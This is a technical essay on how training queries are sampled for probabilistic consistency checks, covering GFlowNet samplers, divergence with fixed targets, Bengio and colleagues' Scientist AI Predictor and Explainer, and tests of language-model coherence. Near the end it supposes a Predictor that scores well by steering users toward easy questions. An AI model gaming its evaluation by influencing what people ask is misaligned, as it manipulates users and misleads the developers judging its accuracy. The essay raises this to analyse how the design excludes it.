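The ordinary penalty adjusts every answer in a check. A designer who trusts some answers more can hold them fixed and adjust only the rest. In the example with events A and B, fixing the three correct answers would move Q(A given B) from 0.6 to the correct value, 0.40/0.5 = 0.8. The ordinary penalty instead moves all three away from their correct values.

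Fixed targets are risky when they come from the network being trained. Temporal-difference learning uses such targets, and reinforcement-learning researchers showed in the 1990s that it can diverge. With a linear model, it converges if training samples states as often as the policy being evaluated visits them, but under other sampling distributions the estimates can grow without limit.

The same thing can happen with product-rule checks. Suppose the conditionals are correct, and a single weight w controls the errors in two marginals. The error in ln M(S) is w, the error in ln M(S, i) is 2w, and the correct value of w is zero. Training uses two kinds of check:

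- One adjusts M(S) toward the value implied by M(S, i), which it treats as fixed. The loss is (w − 2w)², but only the first w can move, so the gradient is 2(w − 2w) = −2w. Each step makes w larger.
- The other adjusts M(S, i) toward a known correct value. The loss is (2w)² and the gradient is 8w, so each step makes w smaller.

If a fraction p of the checks are of the first kind, the average gradient is (8 − 10p)w, so the query distribution determines whether training converges. It converges when p is below 0.8 and diverges when p is above 0.8. Following complete paths from S to the known value uses both checks equally often, so p is 0.5 and the error shrinks. With p = 0.9 and a step size of 0.1, an error of 0.1 grows by 10% per step on average and reaches about 12 after 50 steps.

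A common precaution is to take the targets from an older copy of the network and refresh that copy only occasionally. In this example, doing so slows the growth but doesn't stop it. At p = 0.9, the error settles at 1.38 times its old value between refreshes, and the threshold is still 0.8.

Ordinary consistency penalties don't have this problem, because the gradient passes through every answer. In the example, the first check's loss is then w², and both checks shrink the error for any p. Madan and colleagues similarly compare GFlowNet losses to "residual gradient" methods in reinforcement learning, which adjust both ends of each comparison. The query distribution still affects which errors remain and how quickly they shrink, but with small enough steps it can't make the average penalty grow. Two-stage training also avoids this kind of feedback, because its fixed conditionals come from a separate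 network and don't change when the marginal network does.

The divergence result therefore applies here when three conditions all hold: the training code blocks the gradient through some answers, those answers share weights with the answers it adjusts, and the checks come from a distribution that gives too little weight to checks tied to known values.

### Samplers that depend on the network

Another problem arises when the network's own weights determine which checks it trains on. GFlowNets usually train on paths they generate, and a marginalization model can train on its own samples. Dall'Antonia and colleagues show that the gradient of the expected loss in this case has two parts. One part reduces the errors on the sampled paths, and the other, which they call the score term, moves the sampling away from paths with large errors.

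Suppose a network has residuals of 0.1 and 2 on two checks and samples them equally often. The average squared residual is about 2.0. If the network instead samples the first check 99% of the time, the average falls to 0.05, although neither answer has improved.

Standard training avoids this by leaving out the score term. Dall'Antonia and colleagues call the remaining part a semi-gradient, meaning that the sampler is held fixed. In reinforcement learning, the same word describes temporal-difference learning with the target held fixed.

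Reversing the sign of the score term would direct sampling toward large errors. This works in principle when the sampler is a separate network, as in Adaptive Teachers. But if the network being trained is also the sampler and already generates an object too often, the error on that object can make it generate the object even more often, and training can settle at a wrong distribution.

Negative Reinforce Dynamics applies the reversed term only to paths that the network generates too rarely. It provably converges to the right distribution in an idealized setting with exact averages, continuous time and a free parameter for every path. In experiments with four runs per method, it had the lowest average error on all four distribution-matching tasks. On a target shaped like two rings, its total variation distance was 0.11, compared with 0.64 for ordinary trajectory balance.

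They also counted how many different peptides each method found that a computer model rated as likely to be active:

| Method | Separate exploring network | Peptides found (geometric mean) |
|---|---|---|
| Negative Reinforce Dynamics | No | 11,637 |
| ACE, an adversarial sampler | Yes | 2,674 |
| Adaptive Teachers | Yes | 218 |
| Trajectory balance | No | 111 |

ACE did better in one of the four runs, and ACE or Adaptive Teachers found objects with higher rewards on some other sequence tasks. Still, a designer doesn't always need a second network.

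The method doesn't transfer directly to swap checks. In a GFlowNet, the reward is known, so the sign of the residual shows whether the network generates a path too often or too rarely. But the sign of a swap residual depends only on which of the two orders comes first in the formula.

### Moving objectives

A sampler that selects checks based on their current residuals changes the training objective at every step, even if no gradient passes through the sampler. Reducing the residual on one check can increase it on another, which the sampler then selects more often. The average logged penalty also becomes hard to interpret, since it may rise because the sampler is selecting harder checks.

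In the earlier example of a small network, the residuals on two checks are t and 1 − t. Each training step penalizes the check with the larger residual and reduces that residual by 20%. As a result, t never settles at the best compromise, t = 0.5.

| How training picks the check | Range over which t keeps swinging |
|---|---|
| Measures the residuals at every step | 0.44 to 0.56 |
| Measures them every ten steps | 0.10 to 0.90 |
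| Measures them every ten steps, with half the draws uniform | about 0.30 to 0.70 |
| Measures them every ten steps, with network steps a tenth the size | 0.45 to 0.55 |

Outdated residuals turn a small oscillation into a large one. Mixing in uniform draws halves the large oscillation, as does capping either check at 75% of the draws. Smaller steps nearly eliminate it, but training then takes about ten times as many steps.

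Experiments have tested some of these remedies, though mostly as parts of larger methods. Replay reuses older checks, which should stabilize the objective, but results were mixed on Kim and colleagues' tasks. With single-step checks on the 128 × 128 grid, loss-based replay increased the distance from the target by about 30%.

Kim and colleagues chose a different mix of Student, Teacher and replay samples for each kind of task, but they don't report what happens when only the mix changes. Mixing plausibly makes training more stable, but without that comparison the effect is unmeasured.

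Kim and colleagues proposed local search to help the Teacher keep up with a changing Student. The search takes an object that the Teacher has generated, undoes the second half of its construction, rebuilds it, and keeps the new version if the Teacher's reward is higher. On the four-dimensional grid with sides of 32, adding four rounds of this search to every sixteenth batch gave the best results for both the number of modes found and the distance from the target. They believe that most of the gain came from a steadier objective, but they did not isolate that effect, and the gain may instead have come from finding better training items.

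On a 32-dimensional continuous problem, a related search that follows the slope of the target distribution barely changed the Teacher's results. One measure of coverage, ideally 164.7, went from 165.80 to 165.79. Without a Teacher, the same search improved loss-based replay from 210.4 to 169.0. Local search seems to help most when the sampler is still missing much of the target.

Kim and colleagues mention delayed updates as an existing technique but don't test them, and neither they nor Dall'Antonia and colleagues test capped weights. The argument for slow updates is theoretical. Hu and colleagues' convergence rates for GFlowNets hold only while the training distribution changes slowly relative to the network's progress. Capping the weights has a similar justification because it limits how far the training distribution can move from a fixed one, but it also limits how much extra training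 the worst contradictions can get.

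## Choosing checks among natural-language statements

A table of medical records has a fixed list of variables, so a designer can define the possible masks and decide how to sample them. Some proposed systems would instead accept any sentence as a variable. A doctor could ask for the probability that "this fever will pass within three days" given that "the patient returned from Kenya last week". Nobody could list every possible sentence in advance.

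Uniform sampling is little help in choosing which statements to check. There is no uniform distribution over an infinite set of sentences. A length limit makes the set finite, but a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens still allows about 10^470 strings of 100 tokens, nearly all of them gibberish. Even if only meaningful sentences were sampled, a fact with a thousand phrasings would get a thousand times the weight of a fact with only one.

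Most random pairs of sentences are also unrelated. Suppose a designer collects a million sentences, each related to 20 others. Only one random pair in 50,000 is related, so a million random swap checks would include about 20 related pairs. The other checks are mostly wasted. For example, if "it rained in Lima" doesn't change the network's answer about the fever, and the fever doesn't change its answer about Lima, the swap check passes automatically. The designer therefore needs a way to propose related sentences.

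### Checks that depend on meaning

Passing every swap check guarantees a joint distribution over the sentences' truth values, but that distribution can give positive probability to impossible combinations. Suppose a network gives a probability of 0.7 to each of "the infection is bacterial" and "the infection is not bacterial", and treats the two sentences as independent. The swap check passes because 0.7 × 0.7 is the same in either order, but the joint distribution gives a 49% chance that both sentences are true.

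Ruling this out takes checks based on what the sentences mean. Samiei, Shakerinava and colleagues (2026), in *Local Inconsistency Resolution*, work with probability tables whose variables are already defined, so they don't face this problem. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, do face it, and test language models on three rules:

- Normalization: if exactly one of several outcomes must happen, their probabilities sum to one.
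- Monotonicity: a film can't be more likely to score at least 95% with critics than to score at least 90%.
- Extensionality: two descriptions of the same event get the same probability.

A penalty based on these rules can do harm if someone misjudges how the sentences are related. Treating two different events as paraphrases, for example, would push correct answers toward each other. Swap checks avoid this risk because they hold for any two sentences. So does the law of total probability,

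P(y) = P(z) · P(y | z) + P(not z) · P(y | not z),

which holds for any sentence z. The difficulty there is choosing a z that matters to y.

### The Scientist AI Predictor and its Explainer

Bengio and colleagues propose a network, the Scientist AI Predictor, that would estimate probabilities for natural-language statements. Its target is the Bayesian posterior, the probabilities that follow from a prior and a fixed dataset. They set out requirements for such a system rather than a finished algorithm.

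A query (x, y) is a request for the probability of y given x. Both x and y can be built from statements using "and" and "not". The Predictor answers a fixed family of queries of bounded length and keeps no memory between queries.

Most text records what people claimed, which may not be true. A preparation step would therefore turn "the infection is bacterial" into "Dr Lee wrote on 3 May that the infection is bacterial". The original statement becomes latent, meaning that the data does not record whether it is true. Only direct measurements, computed results and proven statements enter the data as plain facts.

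The training objective, J, must be zero if the Predictor matches the posterior on every query in the family, and positive otherwise. This requirement is stronger than coherence, since an estimator that answers 0.5 to every query would have a positive J if the posterior differs from 0.5 on any of them.

A second trained model, the Explainer, proposes a small set of latent statements that may help to explain a query. The Predictor then estimates the probability of each latent statement and of the answer given those statements. Suppose the query asks whether a patient's fever will pass within three days of starting antibiotics (y), and the Explainer proposes "the infection is bacterial" (z). The Predictor gives these answers:

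- Q(z) = 0.5
- Q(y given z) = 0.9
- Q(y given not z) = 0.1

Averaging over z gives 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5. If the Predictor's direct answer is 0.8, the two answers differ by 1.39 in log-odds. If the Explainer had proposed "it rained in Lima" instead, both conditional answers would have been 0.8 and the check would have missed the contradiction. In effect, the Explainer helps determine the query distribution, though Bengio and colleagues present the Explainer mainly as a way to save computation. Ten latent statements have 1,024 combinations of truth values, so the system would average over a sample of them.

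The Explainer also affects what the Predictor learns, because training adjusts the Predictor's probabilities for the latent statements. Whenever a query involves someone's claim, the Explainer must include the truth of that claim among its latent statements. This requirement is meant to teach the Predictor about the world as well as about what people say.

Bengio and colleagues argue that an explanation that sounds plausible but doesn't support its conclusion must violate some probabilistic constraint among its statements, and that J would penalize the violation. But training can penalize only violations of the constraints it samples. An Explainer that kept proposing statements on which the two routes already agreed would leave contradictions among other statements in place.

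### What the design requires of training queries

Bengio and colleagues define J as the average loss on single queries drawn from a training distribution π. They require π to give at least a fraction τ of its weight to safety queries, which ask how releasing an answer would affect the probability of a specified harm. In use, a guardrail would withhold any answer predicted to raise the log-odds of that harm by at least a set threshold. An error on a safety query could therefore let a dangerous answer through.

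The density-ratio bound limits the average loss on safety queries to J/τ, which is 0.01 if J is 0.0001 and τ is 1%. As before, the bound is much weaker for the rarest queries in the group than for the group as a whole.

π is also required to treat symmetric futures alike. If a fair coin will decide whether a patient in a trial gets a drug or a placebo, training must include queries about the drug as often as queries about the placebo. More generally, the condition covers any relabelling of future events that leaves the past and the prior probabilities unchanged. It is one of several measures intended to keep training from favouring one outcome over another.

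The rest of π is open, including the size of τ and how to sample ordinary queries. But the requirement on J implies that all queries in the family must somehow influence the loss, even if rarely, because otherwise the Predictor could answer some of them wrongly without raising J.

The argument that the Predictor will be accurate uses a different distribution, the distribution of queries in use. Bengio and colleagues assume that, with enough training, the Predictor's answers come close to the posterior on nearly all of those queries. They then prove that unjustified confidence, such as an answer above 95% when the posterior is below 90%, becomes rare. They do not prove that training on π produces this convergence. As with any conditional estimator, that depends on coverage and generalization.

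### Attention and control

Samiei, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues describe an algorithm that makes the choice of checks explicit. It starts with a collection of probability tables that may contradict each other. It measures their inconsistency by searching for the joint distribution that best fits the tables and adding up the remaining mismatches, each measured as a KL divergence.

In each round, the algorithm sets attention, which is how much each table counts toward the inconsistency, and control, which is how far each table may change. It then adjusts the tables under control to reduce the inconsistency among the tables under attention.

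The fever example has three tables: the probability of z, the probabilities of y given z and given not z, and the direct probability of y. Taken together, the first two imply that y has probability 0.5, while the third gives 0.8. For two estimates p and q of the same yes-or-no probability, the smallest total mismatch is

−2 ln(√(pq) + √((1 − p)(1 − q))),

which is about 0.105 for 0.5 and 0.8. The best compromise gives y a probability of 2/3.

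With attention on any two of the three tables, the measured inconsistency is zero:

- The probability of z and the conditional probabilities fit together, since they simply imply 0.5 for y.
- The probability of z and the direct answer fit together, because neither limits how z and y are related.
- The conditional probabilities and the direct answer fit together if z has probability 0.875.

Under this measure, attending to only some of the tables can never overestimate the total inconsistency. Leaving out a table removes a term that can't be negative, so the best fit to the remaining tables is at least as good. This resembles the problem with swap checks in which any three answers agree but all four together conflict.

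Control determines how the contradiction gets resolved once all three tables are under attention.

| Table under control | One way to remove the contradiction |
|---|---|
| Direct answer | Lower Q(y) from 0.8 to 0.5 |
| Probability of the latent statement | Raise Q(z) from 0.5 to 0.875 |
| Conditional answers | Change them from 0.9 and 0.1 to 1.0 and 0.6 |

These changes have different medical implications. A designer with a reliable laboratory estimate for z could hold Q(z) fixed, as described earlier for trusted answers.

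Samiei and colleagues tested three attention strategies on four artificial graphs, each with four to seven variables and three to six tables. They filled the tables with random probabilities that generally conflicted, then ran the algorithm for 20 rounds. The last column shows how far the best-fitting joint distribution moved, in total variation distance.

| Tables under attention in each round | Inconsistency removed | Change in joint distribution |
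|---|---|---|
| All | 99.23% | 0.391 |
| A random half | 72.19% | 0.263 |
| All those involving one randomly chosen variable | 99.37% | 0.319 |

Focusing on one variable worked as well as attending to everything, probably because tables that share a variable are more likely to conflict. This favours choosing related checks over random ones, but none of the graphs contained sentences, and in graphs this small, the tables for one variable can be most of the graph. The result for random halves also needs careful interpretation, because on the smallest graph half of three tables rounds down to one, and one table can't contradict itself. An exact calculation would have left that table unchanged, so the improvement there must have come from the approximate search for the best joint distribution.

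Attention can also depend on the size of a contradiction. For GFlowNets, Samiei and colleagues set attention equal to the log ratio between a path's forward and backward probabilities. The inconsistency then equals the usual squared log ratio divided by the path's length, so longer paths count less. On four grid problems, this change generally sped up early training, and every version found all the modes.

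### Which checks language models fail

Language models already answer probability questions about sentences, so tests can show which checks are worth penalizing. Potash's test of seven models used the law of total probability. For each item, Potash gave a model a few records and asked, in separate calls, for the probability of an event, of each state of a latent variable, and of the event given each state. In one item, news sources disagreed about whether a textile plant would close. The records implied a 25.8% chance that one newspaper was careful. The probability of closure was 11.4% if the newspaper was careful and 37.4% if it was careless, for a weighted average of 30.7%.

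Potash kept only items where the event's probability was between 0.1 and 0.9 and differed by at least 0.10 to 0.15 between latent states. This removed many checks that a model could trivially pass, such as the one about rain in Lima. Each model answered the same 1,590 prompts. Some questions came in three wordings, to distinguish contradictions that persist across wordings from answers that vary with the phrasing.

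| Model | Average residual (log-odds) | Persistent residual | Variation with wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.34 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.51 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.50 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.53 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.64 |

The persistent residual can exceed the average because it is a root mean square over a smaller set of items, so a few large failures count heavily. Its 95% interval excluded zero for GPT, DeepSeek, Gemini and Haiku. Gemini and GLM had the same average residual, but more of Gemini's persisted across wordings, so averaging several phrasings would help GLM more. Variation with wording is also a contradiction, since paraphrases should get the same probability, and a designer could penalize it directly in training with paraphrase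 checks.

Average residuals varied widely with the type of item. On artificial items that stated every number, no model's average exceeded 0.055. On claims with several linked parts and only verbal descriptions of the odds, Gemini's was 0.64 and Haiku's was 0.80. All seven models passed the simplest check, that the probabilities of the latent states sum to one. Their sums were typically within about 0.02 of one, so a penalty on normalization alone would have had little to correct.

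These results are also relevant to the Explainer. Averaging over a latent variable gave a more accurate answer than asking directly in only 39–49% of cases, depending on the model. When the two answers differed widely, the averaged one was closer to the truth 64% of the time for Gemini but 28% for Haiku. None of these models had the training that Bengio and colleagues propose, so a Predictor might benefit more from averaging.

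Filbry and colleagues tested normalization, monotonicity and extensionality on three older models: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 2.5 32B. They built ten scenarios for each rule from ForecastBench, a collection of questions about future events. They then looked for Dutch books, sets of bets that lose the model money whatever happens. For example, if exactly one of two outcomes will occur and a model gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5, then at those prices it would pay $1.10 for two bets that together return exactly $1.

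With each question in a separate chat, more than half of the scenarios allowed a Dutch book for almost every combination of model and rule. With the related questions in one chat, the overall rate fell to 10% for Gemini and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma. These are counts of scenarios, so they don't measure how large the contradictions were.

The separate-chat result is more relevant to the Scientist AI Predictor because the Predictor keeps no memory between queries, so any coherence among its answers has to come from its weights.

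Filbry and colleagues also tested how models update their beliefs in the game of 20 Questions, with 40 target animals. They compared each model's probabilities with those that Bayes' rule gives from the model's own estimates of how likely each reply was for each animal. Without step-by-step reasoning, all five models soon moved far from the Bayesian result. Reasoning helped all three models that supported it, and Gemma 4 31B stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions. Potash found no sign that longer reasoning about the same question improved coherence. The two results are compatible if whether a model reasons matters more than how long it reasons.

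### Generating related statements

The methods used to build these tests could also supply checks for training. Potash generated 1,500 items from templates, so the relations hold by construction. For more varied language, Gemini split factual claims into parts so that each claim was true exactly when all its parts were. It also replaced the names with invented ones to stop models from answering from memory. After audits by Gemini and then Claude, 849 of the original 1,500 claims remained. The whole process cost about $51.

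The screening matters because a faulty split would lead training to penalize correct answers. Suppose a claim has a probability of 0.4, and the split omits a condition that is true half the time, independently of the other parts. Those parts then have a joint probability of 0.8. A penalty that required the two probabilities to be equal would push at least one correct answer away from the truth.

Generated checks also inherit the limits of their templates. Haiku's average residual was 0.11 on verbally described fault diagnoses but 0.80 on the verbal multi-part claims. Training on diagnoses alone could leave the larger contradictions in multi-part claims uncorrected.

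Potash also cites work by Paleka and colleagues that scores forecasting models by the consistency of logically related forecasts but does not train on the contradictions. Dragonevskiy's adversarial training, described earlier, did train on contradictions, but it needed an added reward for calibration to keep the answers informative.

### Whether users' questions can shape training

Logged questions are an obvious guide to future use, but weighting training toward them may conflict with another part of the Scientist AI design. Bengio and colleagues rule out any feedback loop in which the Predictor's deployed answers generate training gradients. They also rule out rewarding or selecting a Predictor during training for the consequences of deploying it. Otherwise, training might favour answers that influence events over accurate ones.

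They do not discuss weighting by logged questions, so the conflict is an inference. The conflict arises because answers affect what people ask next. Suppose users start with equal numbers of questions about infections and heart disease. Each answer to these initial infection questions prompts three more questions about infections, while answers about heart disease prompt none. Questions about infections then make up 80% of the log. If the average loss is 0.01 on infection questions and 0.09 on heart disease questions, the average loss over the log is 0.026, compared with 0.05 if both subjects had equal weight.

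A developer who scored each candidate Predictor on the questions its own users asked would favour candidates that drew users toward easy subjects, which would reward a consequence of deployment. Scoring every candidate on the same log of questions prevents this, because no candidate can then improve its score by changing what users ask.

A shared log would still let past answers influence which subjects the next Predictor learns best. It would not change which answers are correct, because the posterior remains the ideal solution as long as every query keeps some weight. Bengio and colleagues allow developers to add post-deployment observations to the dataset for a later training run. Those observations are evidence for the Predictor to explain, and it is unclear whether the same permission should extend to query weights.

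Fixing the query set before deployment would avoid the loop. Designers could write the queries with experts, generate them from templates, or collect questions that patients have already asked doctors. None of these sources depends on the Predictor's answers. But a fixed set becomes outdated, for example when a new disease appears. Designers could update it with questions from people who don't use the Predictor, though the Predictor's answers might still reach those people indirectly.

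A fixed set may also violate the symmetry condition on π. In the trial where a fair coin assigns treatments, patients might ask about getting the drug nine times as often as about the placebo. Giving both queries the average of their weights would restore the symmetry. No query would lose more than half its weight, so the ratio R between use and training would be at most 2. Finding the symmetries is harder, and Bengio and colleagues expect them to be complex in all but simple cases.

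Searching for contradictions during training seems easier to reconcile with the design, because the residuals depend on answers the Predictor gives during training, not on the effects of releasing them. But the search would make π change as the Predictor changes, whereas Bengio and colleagues define J as an average over a single distribution. Importance weights could keep J fixed, but they would undo the extra emphasis the search puts on the worst contradictions.
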